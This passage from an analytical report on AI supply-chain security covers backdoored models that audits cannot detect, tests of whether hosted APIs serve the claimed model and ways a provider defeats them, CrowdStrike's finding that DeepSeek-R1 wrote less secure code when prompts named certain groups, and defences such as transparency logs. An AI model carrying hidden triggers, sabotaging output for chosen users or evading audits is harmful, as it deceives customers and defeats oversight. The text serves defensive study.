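20 × 100 = 2,000 times

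as accurate as the score that the bank gets. The company can also still choose where the score falls within the margin. A second version of the method loses less accuracy and removes any systematic bias, but it assumes that the errors in the real-world data are harmless random noise.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show how to produce an entire clean model for some yes-or-no questions, such as those where the true rule depends on only a few of the inputs or is a shallow decision tree. This requires some correctly labelled examples.

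None of these methods requires the bank to trust the company. The bank can check the model's overall accuracy itself. The methods also assume that the true rule has a simple form and that the bank knows how the inputs are distributed. Those assumptions might be reasonable for a credit score, but nobody knows of a comparably simple rule for what makes a good answer from the insurer's chatbot. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

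### Checking each input as it arrives

An attacker who uses a backdoor has to send the trigger to the model, so a defender could check inputs as they arrive instead of searching for the trigger beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a clean model, then receives a random input to use as the trigger and must produce a second model of the same general kind. This second model must give the wrong answer on the trigger but differ from the clean model on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender is given either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must say which pair it was given.

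A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible this kind of model is. It is the largest number of inputs to which such models can assign every possible combination of yes and no. If d is 1,000, the backdoor has to affect far fewer than one input in 1,000 to meet this condition.

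Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because the defender trains new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers. If the backdoor is rare, most samples miss it, so most of the new models learn only the normal behaviour. The new models then vote on the suspicious input, and the defender rejects the input if their vote differs from the suspect model's answer.

In general this takes far too long to compute, but it is feasible for any kind of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Small decision trees are easier still if all inputs are equally likely, because the defender only needs to check whether the input ends up unusually deep in the tree. However, Christiano and colleagues also prove that no feasible defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can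 implement any such circuit, so no feasible defence can work for all neural networks either.

The random choice of trigger also favours the defender, and Christiano and colleagues say defence would be impossible without it. But a dishonest provider would choose its own trigger, so their positive results do not protect the bank against an attack planned around a particular input.

### Proving that the training was honest

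The client could ask the company to prove that it trained the model as agreed, instead of examining the finished model. Cryptographic methods let one computer prove to another that it ran a certain program on certain data, without the second repeating the work. A company that trained the model differently would almost certainly fail the check.

According to Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper, producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the proof has to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the program. In both the random-feature construction and the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, the company follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Forethought's Plan A, which relies on tamper-proof records of the training data, would therefore miss both backdoors unless it also recorded where the random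 numbers came from.

The client could supply the random numbers itself or require the company to prove that it drew them properly. Several independent servers could also generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the company followed the agreed recipe. That is enough if the client chose the data and the method and is only renting computing power. A bank that hires a company for its expertise usually has no recipe of its own to compare with, and the 2022 paper leaves this harder case open. The proof would still be valid if the agreed data contained a few hundred poisoned documents.

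### Evidence outside the model

The theorems limit only what an auditor can learn by examining the model, so the bank may still learn of a backdoor from people and records. Someone at the company has to write the code that plants the backdoor and store the key, and applicants have to hear about the service before they can buy it. Any of these people could talk, and the code could turn up in a search of the company's machines. ByteDance's engineers identified their saboteur from this kind of evidence, not from the models he had damaged.

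A single customer could expose the random-feature backdoor by giving the bank both the original application and the altered one. The bank could subtract one from the other to get the key, add the key to other applications, and see the answers reverse. With the signature backdoor, one triggered application would not let the bank make more. But if the bank had the weights and could find the public key in them, it could search all its past applications for valid signatures and identify everyone who had used the service.

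A leaked key could also help with attribution. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest company could deliberately plant their kind of backdoor to prove that it had trained a model, since nobody else could feasibly produce a working key. Checking the key takes only two queries. The same check would link a leaked key to whoever trained the bank's model, but would not identify the employee responsible. The company could claim that it had planted the backdoor only to prove ownership, so the bank would need other evidence, such as messages or payments from applicants, to show that the company had sold approvals.

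## Serving one customer a different model, and designs that prevent it

A bank that holds its loan model's weights can at least search them for signs of tampering. The insurer whose chatbot runs at a cloud company can't do this, because it only sends text over a network and gets text back.

Between the question and the reply, the cloud company makes several choices that the insurer can't see. It picks the weights and the precision at which to run them, adds hidden instructions to the question, sets how randomly the model chooses its words, and may run filters that block or rewrite the reply. It also knows which account sent the question, because it bills that account, so it could make any of these choices differently for one customer. The reply usually includes a model name, but the cloud company's software writes it, so the name doesn't prove which model ran.

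Asking a model what it is does not help much in detecting a substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models other than Meta's Llama a hidden instruction to call themselves Llama, and the models usually did so. Even without such an instruction, models asked about their size or precision answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time.

### Testing whether the right model is answering

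Most research on this problem concerns providers who secretly serve a cheaper model to cut costs. The tests that detect this substitution would work the same way against a provider with worse motives.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer reveals little, but many answers to the same prompts form a pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a statistical test on this. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model, sends the same prompts to the copy and to the service, and compares the two sets of answers. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If A is the average similarity among the copy's answers, B the average among the service's answers, and C the average between the two sets, then

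distance = A + B − 2C

If the same model wrote both sets, C is about as large as A and B, and the distance is close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 10 across the sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and counts how often the distance is 4 or more.

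With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models altered by compression or watermarking, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Complete swaps were easier to catch. The test detected every swap among 13 models except some within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (one company's version of one model) that offered Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Heavy compression or a wrongly implemented setting can also change a model's answers, so this result does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints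 all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the results before publication.

### What defeats the tests

A provider can defeat this test by substituting another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent 20 per cent of requests to a compressed version of the model and the rest to the genuine one. The test flagged this service about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. The substitution was hard to detect because the compressed version was so similar to the original.

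The provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, give an auditor much better evidence, but the provider can stop supplying them.

Substitute models are harder to detect because honest providers also run the same model differently. They choose their own settings for randomness, penalise repeated words, or add standing instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for these differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, since an honest setting changes all the answers together. A substitute model produces individual answers that are still surprising after the adjustment, and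 the test counts these.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of the 26 honest endpoints tested. The table gives the chance of using 200 requests to catch a provider that answers 10 per cent of requests with another model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Older Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
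| Qwen3.8-27B | Older Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |

After the researchers recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same honest variation, it detected none of the main substitutes at this rate. The new test is clearly better, but in the more realistic setting it completely failed to detect one substitute, even with 400 requests.

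An audit needs more requests when substitution is rarer. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), if a provider substitutes a fraction ε of its answers, the number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/ε in favourable cases and 1/ε² in others. An audit that takes 200 requests when ε is 10 per cent would therefore take between 2,000 and 20,000 when ε is 1 per cent.

Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Real Money, Fake Models* that experiments in 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a failed check does not establish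 the operator's intent. A reseller could have been cheated by its own supplier.

All these audits assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that attacks only the insurer would serve auditors the genuine model, so the insurer would have to run the test from its own account. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the insurer has no genuine copy to test against, but it could open a second account under another name and compare the two accounts' answers.

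That would catch a wholesale swap. It would probably miss a change that affects only a few requests. If the provider alters one answer in 10,000, the chance that 200 random test requests include even one altered answer is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 per cent

### Less secure code for some groups

A single model can also behave differently for different customers, without anyone swapping in another model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the answers.

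The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the model's standing instruction. Most versions added a phrase about the client, such as its business or location, that had nothing to do with the task. They ran every combination five times:

121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 answers

Another language model rated the security of each answer. A person also rated 85 of the answers, and the model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code, judged by the person's ratings.

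DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19 per cent of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the client was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, in some cases after planning a full answer in its written reasoning.

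A standard formula shows how many answers a tester needs from each group to detect a difference of this size. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each version of the instruction, which gives about a 59 per cent chance. Five answers to the same task also carry less information than answers to five different tasks.

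Comparing 120 versions with the plain one at a 5 per cent risk each would produce about six false alarms if none of the phrases had any effect. To keep the risk at 5 per cent for the whole set, the tester has to replace 1.96 with about 3.53, which raises n to about 1,000. Pooling all the versions that mention Tibet would help. CrowdStrike may have done something like this, but it does not describe its statistical test.

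Another weakness of the headline comparison is that it changes two things at once, so some of the increase could come from the industrial control system rather than from Tibet. CrowdStrike's list of phrases includes the control system without a location, but the article gives no separate result for it.

Even if the effect is real, it does not show that DeepSeek intended it. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's political line, as Chinese law requires, and that the model came to associate certain names with bad things in general, a kind of side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Alternatively, the model might write worse code in any unfamiliar context, or the rating model might have rated code more harshly when it contained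 certain names. Deliberate sabotage could produce the same percentages, so establishing intent would take evidence from inside DeepSeek, such as its training data or its staff's messages.

Anyone can repeat the experiment with more prompts and better controls, because the weights are public. But if a hosted service treated one customer this way, only that customer could collect the answers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

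In 2026, a provider's power over its model was at issue in two courts, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he made a formal determination on 3 March.

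One of the laws he used defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage a national security system or maliciously add an unwanted function to it. A provider that tampered with the model it supplied to the military would fit that definition. The government's case did not rest on any known sabotage, so the dispute is about what Anthropic might do.

The government set out its argument in a four-page memo, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the memo, Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and the department would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. The government cited Anthropic's negotiating demands and press statements as evidence of hostility.

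Anthropic replied that it has no such control. It supplies a finished model, which the department or a contractor then runs, and it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To change anything, it would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this account.

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

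A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, when it reviewed a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The 2–1 majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough.

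On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it objects that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. At the start of December, the two rulings still conflicted, and Anthropic had lost under one law and won under the other.

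Anthropic's reply is a good technical answer to the fear of remote control. The reply would be much weaker for a service that Anthropic runs itself, because Anthropic could change the model or the hidden instructions at any time. It also does not rule out a backdoor planted before delivery, which the department's tests might miss, but the government's concession implies that this is true of every supplier of a large model.

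### Why a signature is not enough

Non-equivocation is the guarantee that everyone who asks for a component is shown the same one. Under this guarantee, a provider cannot attack one customer without attacking all of them, so customers have less need to trust the provider. *SoK* (Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), a review of 76 defences for software supply chains, treats non-equivocation as a security objective and signing as only one of the mechanisms that might serve such an objective.

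To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this, developed with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. Signing stops outsiders, like the Notepad++ attackers, who can redirect downloads but lack the signing key.

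Signing does not prevent a laboratory from giving one customer a different model. The laboratory could sign one model for the public and another for the insurer, and both signatures would be valid. The insurer's check would confirm that the file came from the laboratory, but not that anyone else had received the same file.

A transparency log fills this gap. The laboratory must enter the hash of every release in a public record, and the customer's software rejects any file whose hash is not there. The laboratory can still make a special version for the insurer, but it has to list that version publicly.

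Customers don't need to download the whole log to check it. The log combines its entries in pairs, hashes each pair, then pairs and hashes the results, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing any entry would change that final hash. To prove that a file is in a log of about a million entries, the operator supplies only the hashes along the path from that entry to the top:

log₂(1,048,576) = 20 hashes

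A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, so the operator cannot delete an entry without being detected. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one only to the insurer. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses can each check that the log has only grown and sign its final hash. If the customer's software requires several of these signatures, the operator would need the witnesses' help to show the insurer a false log.

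### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A customer using a hosted model receives no file whose hash it could look up, so the server has to prove what it is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, does this for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed it mainly to protect users' data, and one of its stated requirements is that nobody can target a particular user without attempting to compromise the whole system.

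A request goes through these steps:

1. Before putting new server software into use, Apple enters its hash in a public transparency log. It also publishes the software images so that outside researchers can inspect them.
2. The user's device obtains single-use tokens from Apple. Apple signs them without seeing their contents, so a token later proves that its holder may use the service but not who the holder is.
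3. The device sends its request through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple does not see the address.
4. Apple's system proposes several servers that have spare capacity. It does not know who is asking, so it cannot steer a chosen user to a particular machine.
5. Each server presents a signed statement, backed by a key in its hardware, of the software it started with. The device compares this with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with listed software can read it.
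6. The server answers and then deletes the request.

The log and anonymous routing each cover a weakness in the other. With only the log, Apple could list a malicious version and give it to just one person. With only anonymous routing, it could secretly put malicious software on every server. With both, an attacker has to list the malicious version publicly and risk exposing it to any user who reaches a server running it.

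The same applies to someone who physically compromises a few machines. If each request went to one server at random and the attacker controlled 10 out of 10,000, the chance of catching any given request from the intended victim would be

10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 per cent

The attacker could wait for more requests, but would meanwhile be handling about one in every thousand from everybody else.

Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. It also uses anonymous credentials and an outside relay, and adopts the same rule against targeting individual users. It runs on protected hardware from AMD and Nvidia, whereas Apple makes its own chips, and the user's app checks the server's software against a ledger kept by a third party. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips and also hides users' addresses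 behind outside relays. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed it, concluded that it limits the risk to users' data well unless Google as a whole organisation decides otherwise, an exception that matters here because the provider is the suspected attacker.

This kind of protection need not be slow. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia chip with and without its protected mode. When the chip handled 64 requests at once, the protected mode reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent, but users waited about 16 per cent longer for the first word of a response.

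### What these designs leave open

The hardware's statement is only as trustworthy as the company that made the hardware. Apple makes the servers' chips, the devices and the software that performs the checks. Someone who could send one user an altered iPhone update could remove the checks from that phone, so the updates need the same protection as the servers.

The statement also has to cover everything that shapes an answer. If it covers the server's code but not the weights or the hidden instructions, the provider could still change those for one customer. A company that keeps its weights secret could use a log containing only hashes to prove that all its customers get the same model, but outsiders could not learn from the log what the model does, or examine the model itself as they can one on Hugging Face.

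A log also exposes nothing unless someone reads it. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and public logs of certificates have existed for more than a decade. From February 2024, the Croatian company Fina issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare is a large security company, and the certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Once someone looked, the logs made the mistake easy to prove. A small company that relied on a log of AI models would be even less likely to notice a suspicious entry.

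These designs prevent a supplier from sending one customer a different model, but the model every customer receives may still contain a backdoor planted in training. If the backdoor's trigger is the insurer's name, it can activate on the insurer's requests. Anonymous routing hides the insurer's address but won't stop this attack, because the name can appear in the request itself.

Even selective delivery is hard to rule out, because providers normally test several versions at once, release updates gradually and write separate instructions for different clients. If a log lists 500 versions, an extra one for the insurer may go unnoticed.

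Custom models break the rule. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic offers only to national security users, so the public has no copy to compare with the Pentagon's. The insurer's chatbot has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the software firm fine-tuned it for one client. The firm could reduce the problem by leaving the laboratory's published weights unchanged and storing its own changes in a small separate file. The insurer could then check the published weights against a public log, but it would still have to trust the firm about the separate file.

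## How the number of victims affects detection and attribution

If a cloud company alters its answers for one customer, only that customer has the evidence, whereas any one of thousands of customers might notice a change made for everyone. A short formula gives a rough estimate of the difference.

### The expected time to discovery

Suppose N victims have received a malicious component. Each has the same small chance p of noticing it on any given day, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them miss it that day is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one notices is

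1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ Np, if Np is small

Discovery then takes about 1/(Np) days on average. The table uses a p of one in 100,000 only as an illustration, because nobody has measured p.

| Victims | Expected notices per day | Expected time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Less than a day |
| 600 | 0.006 | About 167 days |
| 12 | 0.00012 | About 23 years |
| 1 | 0.00001 | About 274 years |

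With a million victims, Np is too large for the approximation. Under the exact formula, an attack would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undetected through its first day. Detection times would also vary widely around these averages. With 600 victims, half of all attacks would be detected within about 116 days, and roughly one in seven would go undetected for more than twice the average time.

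In the known cases, p varies enormously from attack to attack, so the formula alone does not prove the claim about detection, as it would if p were constant.

### What the cases imply about p

The formula can also be used to estimate p once an attack has been discovered. Multiplying the number of victims by the days before discovery gives the number of victim-days, and p is roughly one divided by that number.

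| Attack | Victims × time before discovery | Implied p per day |
|---|---|---|
| ASUS, 2018 | 1,000,000 × 210 days = 210 million victim-days | 1 in 210 million |
| Notepad++, 2025 | 12 × 150 days = 1,800 victim-days | 1 in 1,800 |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 6,400 × 27 minutes = 120 victim-days | 1 in 120 |

The LiteLLM figure assumes that the 49,000 downloads arrived at a steady rate, so that on average about 6,400 copies were in circulation during the first 27 minutes. Notepad++ probably had more victims than the dozen Kaspersky saw, which would make its p lower. Each estimate also rests on a single discovery time, so even if the formula were exactly right, the true p could plausibly be 40 times lower or nearly four times higher. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the more than million-fold difference between ASUS and LiteLLM.

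The ASUS figure is so low because the malware made no network connections on machines outside its target list, according to Kaspersky. *Operation ShadowHammer* (Kaspersky, 2019) adds that the malware left those machines with only a small settings file containing three dates. The attack lasted seven months, which is close to the 167 days in the first table, but this is a coincidence because p was chosen arbitrarily there and none of the 600 targets discovered the attack.

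In June 2018, some owners of ASUS computers discussed a strange update on Reddit, and one of them sent a file to VirusTotal. Kaspersky later concluded that the file was probably the ordinary ASUS updater, not the update it had downloaded. In September, another owner described a "critical" update with no name, and ASUS's account suggested a virus scan.

It therefore helps to split p into the chance that a victim sees something odd and the chance that the complaint leads to the right diagnosis. If there are ten complaints a day but only one in 1,000 reaches somebody who can diagnose the problem, discovery takes 100 days on average.

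### Experts and shared blind spots

Victims also differ from one another. If each has a different chance of noticing, the expected time to discovery is about

1 ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Suppose a security team with a one-in-50 chance of noticing the attack each day joins the 600 ordinary victims. The sum of the victims' daily chances rises from 0.006 to 0.026, and the expected time to detection falls from 167 days to 38. The team adds more to that sum than the other 600 victims combined, and it can warn them once it notices the attack.

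An attack that reaches more recipients is more likely to reach an expert who can detect it. If one recipient in 10,000 is such an expert, a million recipients will include about 100, whereas 12 recipients picked at random have about a 0.12 per cent chance of including any. An attacker who chooses the recipients can also exclude experts.

The formula assumes that victims notice an attack independently, but many of them rely on the same antivirus program. If a million computers use one scanner that accepts files with a valid ASUS signature, the attack will go undetected on all of them, and their owners will be little better protected than the owner of a single computer. A shared scanner can also reveal an attack on many machines at once, as happened when Kaspersky could recognise the malware and found it on thousands of customers' computers. For automated detection, the number of different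 methods used can matter more than the number of victims.

### Why attackers choose few victims

Targeting costs money. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley writes an attacker's profit as

profit = N × Y × V − C(N)

N is the number of users attacked, Y the share who fall victim, V the average value taken from each victim, and C(N) the cost of the attack. When N doubles, the cost of a targeted attack also doubles, while the cost of a scalable one rises more slowly. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. An attacker might profit from finding out one dog's name, but finding out a million would cost far more than the names are worth.

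Herley considers a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent the same amount on one hour of minimum-wage work per user would reach 386 users, or one for every 900,000 emails the campaign sent. To earn as much, that attacker would have to succeed more often or take more from each victim.

Personalising an attack can raise its success rate. In one experiment, generic phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of people and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent. Spam has even more room to improve, because only about eight in 100 million emails advertising medicines succeed. At that rate, 350 million emails would produce 28 victims, and the targeted attacker could match this by succeeding with one in 14 of her 386 users.

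A malicious software update runs on nearly every computer that installs it, so the mass attacker's success rate is already high. The targeted attacker has much less room to improve on that rate and has to find more valuable victims instead. Herley points out that this works only if a few victims hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have more than the average. The value of AI companies is at least as concentrated, and the laboratories with the most capable models are well known.

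Supply-chain attackers can also avoid some of the work of targeting. Once the attackers controlled ASUS's updates, adding another address to their list took almost no effort. They spent their effort on learning the addresses beforehand, and would have spent more on exploring each victim's computer afterwards. Selective activation therefore combines easy mass delivery with laborious work on a few machines.

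Being discovered is another disadvantage for the attacker. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analyse when a country should use a secret way into an opponent's computers, given that using it today may make it unavailable later. The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* explains that, in their analysis, stealth is the ability of such a resource to stay undiscovered if used, and persistence is its ability to stay undiscovered if unused.

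Stealth has a surprising consequence in the simple formula. Suppose a spy gains information worth v from each victim every day until the attack comes to light. The expected total is

N × v × 1/(Np) = v/p

The number of victims doesn't change the attacker's expected total gain, because twice as many victims would double the daily gain but halve the expected time to discovery. A spy who has to spend money or effort on each extra victim therefore does better with a few who are valuable and unlikely to discover the attack. A password thief needs only minutes with each victim, so every additional one adds to the gain even if the attack lasts only an hour. This fits the long attack on a few Notepad++ users and the short attacks on many LiteLLM users.

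The need to make a profit does not limit every attacker. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* applies its analysis to criminals who must make a profit, and treats high-assurance settings separately. A government that wants one laboratory's model may be willing to spend more than any thief could earn from it.

### Watchful targets and silent mass attacks

Valuable organisations usually watch their systems more closely, which raises p as targeting lowers N, but the higher p can offset only a moderate reduction in N. For 12 victims to discover an attack as quickly as 600 ordinary ones, each would have to be 50 times as likely to notice it. This seems realistic, because the Notepad++ figures imply a p about 55 times the one in the first table. But for 12 victims to produce the ten notices a day expected from a million, each would need an unrealistic 83 per cent chance of noticing the attack each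 day.

Important targets do not always notice attacks quickly. Stuxnet, malware aimed at industrial control equipment, was active for at least three years before anyone discovered it, according to *Exploration of Mobile Device Behavior for Mitigating Advanced Persistent Threats (APT)*. Threatpost cites an older estimate that attacks exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker lasted 312 days on average.

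An untargeted attack can last just as long if its effects are rare enough. Suppose a million people each send ten requests a day to a backdoored model, and the trigger occurs by accident once in a billion requests. Somebody sets it off about every 100 days. If only one in 100 of those people recognises the strange answer as an attack, the expected time to discovery is

100 × 100 = 10,000 days ≈ 27 years

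That is longer than the 23 years for a dozen victims in the first table. Accidental discovery of a cryptographic backdoor is so improbable that no realistic number of users would make it likely.

All of this assumes that somebody has to find the attack by chance, but a defender who holds the training data could test it directly. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that poisoning that changes a model as the attacker intends also leaves a statistical difference that a feasible test can detect. The paper's test compares new data with clean data from the same source. On two standard image datasets, it performed about as well as the best existing method.

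This is a serious objection to the idea that detection depends on the number of victims, because one defender could run the test alone. But the test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing, so it could still raise many false alarms or miss many attacks. The defender also needs a source that was once clean, and web data changes for so many innocent reasons that the comparison would be difficult. Someone who uses a model through a hosted service has no training data to test. The result does not contradict the proofs about undetectable backdoors, which concern what an auditor can learn from a finished model.

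### What different samples reveal about an attacker

Investigators often link attacks by comparing pieces of malware and the servers they contact. With n different samples, they can compare n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Kaspersky collected 230 versions of the ASUS malware, which gives

230 × 229 ÷ 2 = 26,335 pairs

A victim with only one sample has no pairs at all.

The ASUS samples contained 14 different target lists of 8 to 307 entries each, and some entries appeared on every list. The attackers had stored the targets' MAC addresses as hashes, but Kaspersky recovered all 600 or so addresses. One belonged to a virtual network adapter and was the same for everyone who used a certain version of VMware, so the attackers had paired it with the address of a real network card. That target may have been a software engineer, since many engineers use VMware.

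The attackers had signed the samples with two genuine ASUS certificates, but not with the stricter kind that ASUS used for its legitimate updater. Kaspersky inferred that they had probably copied the certificates or used a machine that had them installed, without reaching the company's main signing device. It then found other files that had code similar to the malware's, contacted the same server and contained the same leftover folder name.

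The search led to tampered programs from other companies, including video games from Thailand and South Korea. Paganini reports on the website Security Affairs that these programs and the ASUS malware computed hashes of Windows function names in the same way and used the same Windows networking library. He quotes Kaspersky's conclusion that the attackers had compromised at least four companies in a similar way and perhaps three more.

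These comparisons require different samples, which even a large number of victims may not provide. The 49,000 downloads in the October attack on LiteLLM came from a single malicious release, so thousands of victims had much the same evidence. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* proposes that mass attackers keep only one reliable exploit for each version of a program, because developing another takes effort. When attackers repeat an attack, investigators can easily show that many victims suffered it, but they gain little additional evidence about who carried it out.

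Even a good match usually links an attack to other attacks, not to a person. For example, Kaspersky tentatively linked the ASUS attack to Barium. Researchers had already linked Barium to a backdoor called ShadowPad, according to Business Today's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019). Paganini also connects the attack to ShadowPad, but reports that others had attributed ShadowPad to a group called Axiom. Barium and Axiom are labels that investigators give to sets of similar attacks, which may overlap, and neither label identifies who ordered the attack on ASUS's customers or why.

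### How much one victim's logs can show

A victim with nothing to compare can still examine its own logs. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, tested how much of an attack such logs reveal. On Windows and Linux machines that were also doing ordinary work, they re-enacted seven attacks based on real incidents, including one that involved a backdoored model. A program then searched the logs for the main steps of each attack, such as installing the malicious component, downloading more code and sending data out.

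The best single type of log revealed 39 per cent of the expected steps, and all the available logs together revealed 48 per cent. The best pairs revealed 64 per cent, and Tan and colleagues conclude that adding a well-chosen second source improves reconstruction about 1.6-fold. That comparison is shaky because only three of the seven attacks had suitable pairs, while the single-log figure covers six.

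The program also never found a continuous trail from one step to the next. In four cases, the timing made a connection plausible, and in four others there was a gap, the longest about six days. A common problem was that two logs shared no identifier, such as a process number or network address, to show that they described the same activity.

A skilled investigator could do better than this program, which used deliberately cautious rules. When Tan and colleagues checked 14 missing steps by hand, they blamed the rules for ten and ambiguous evidence for the other four. They also labelled traces of the attacks by hand, and found traces of every break-in, every connection to the attacker's server and every transfer of data out of the network. But they found traces of only 6 of the 16 phases in which the attacker explored the machine, collected files or looked for passwords. This matters for attribution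 because a victim might be able to prove that data left its network without knowing what the attacker had been looking for.

In the attack with the backdoored model, the program missed the download, the step that could show where the model came from. A victim's logs cover only its own network, so Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to learn who had attacked it.

### Tracing a bad answer to poisoned data

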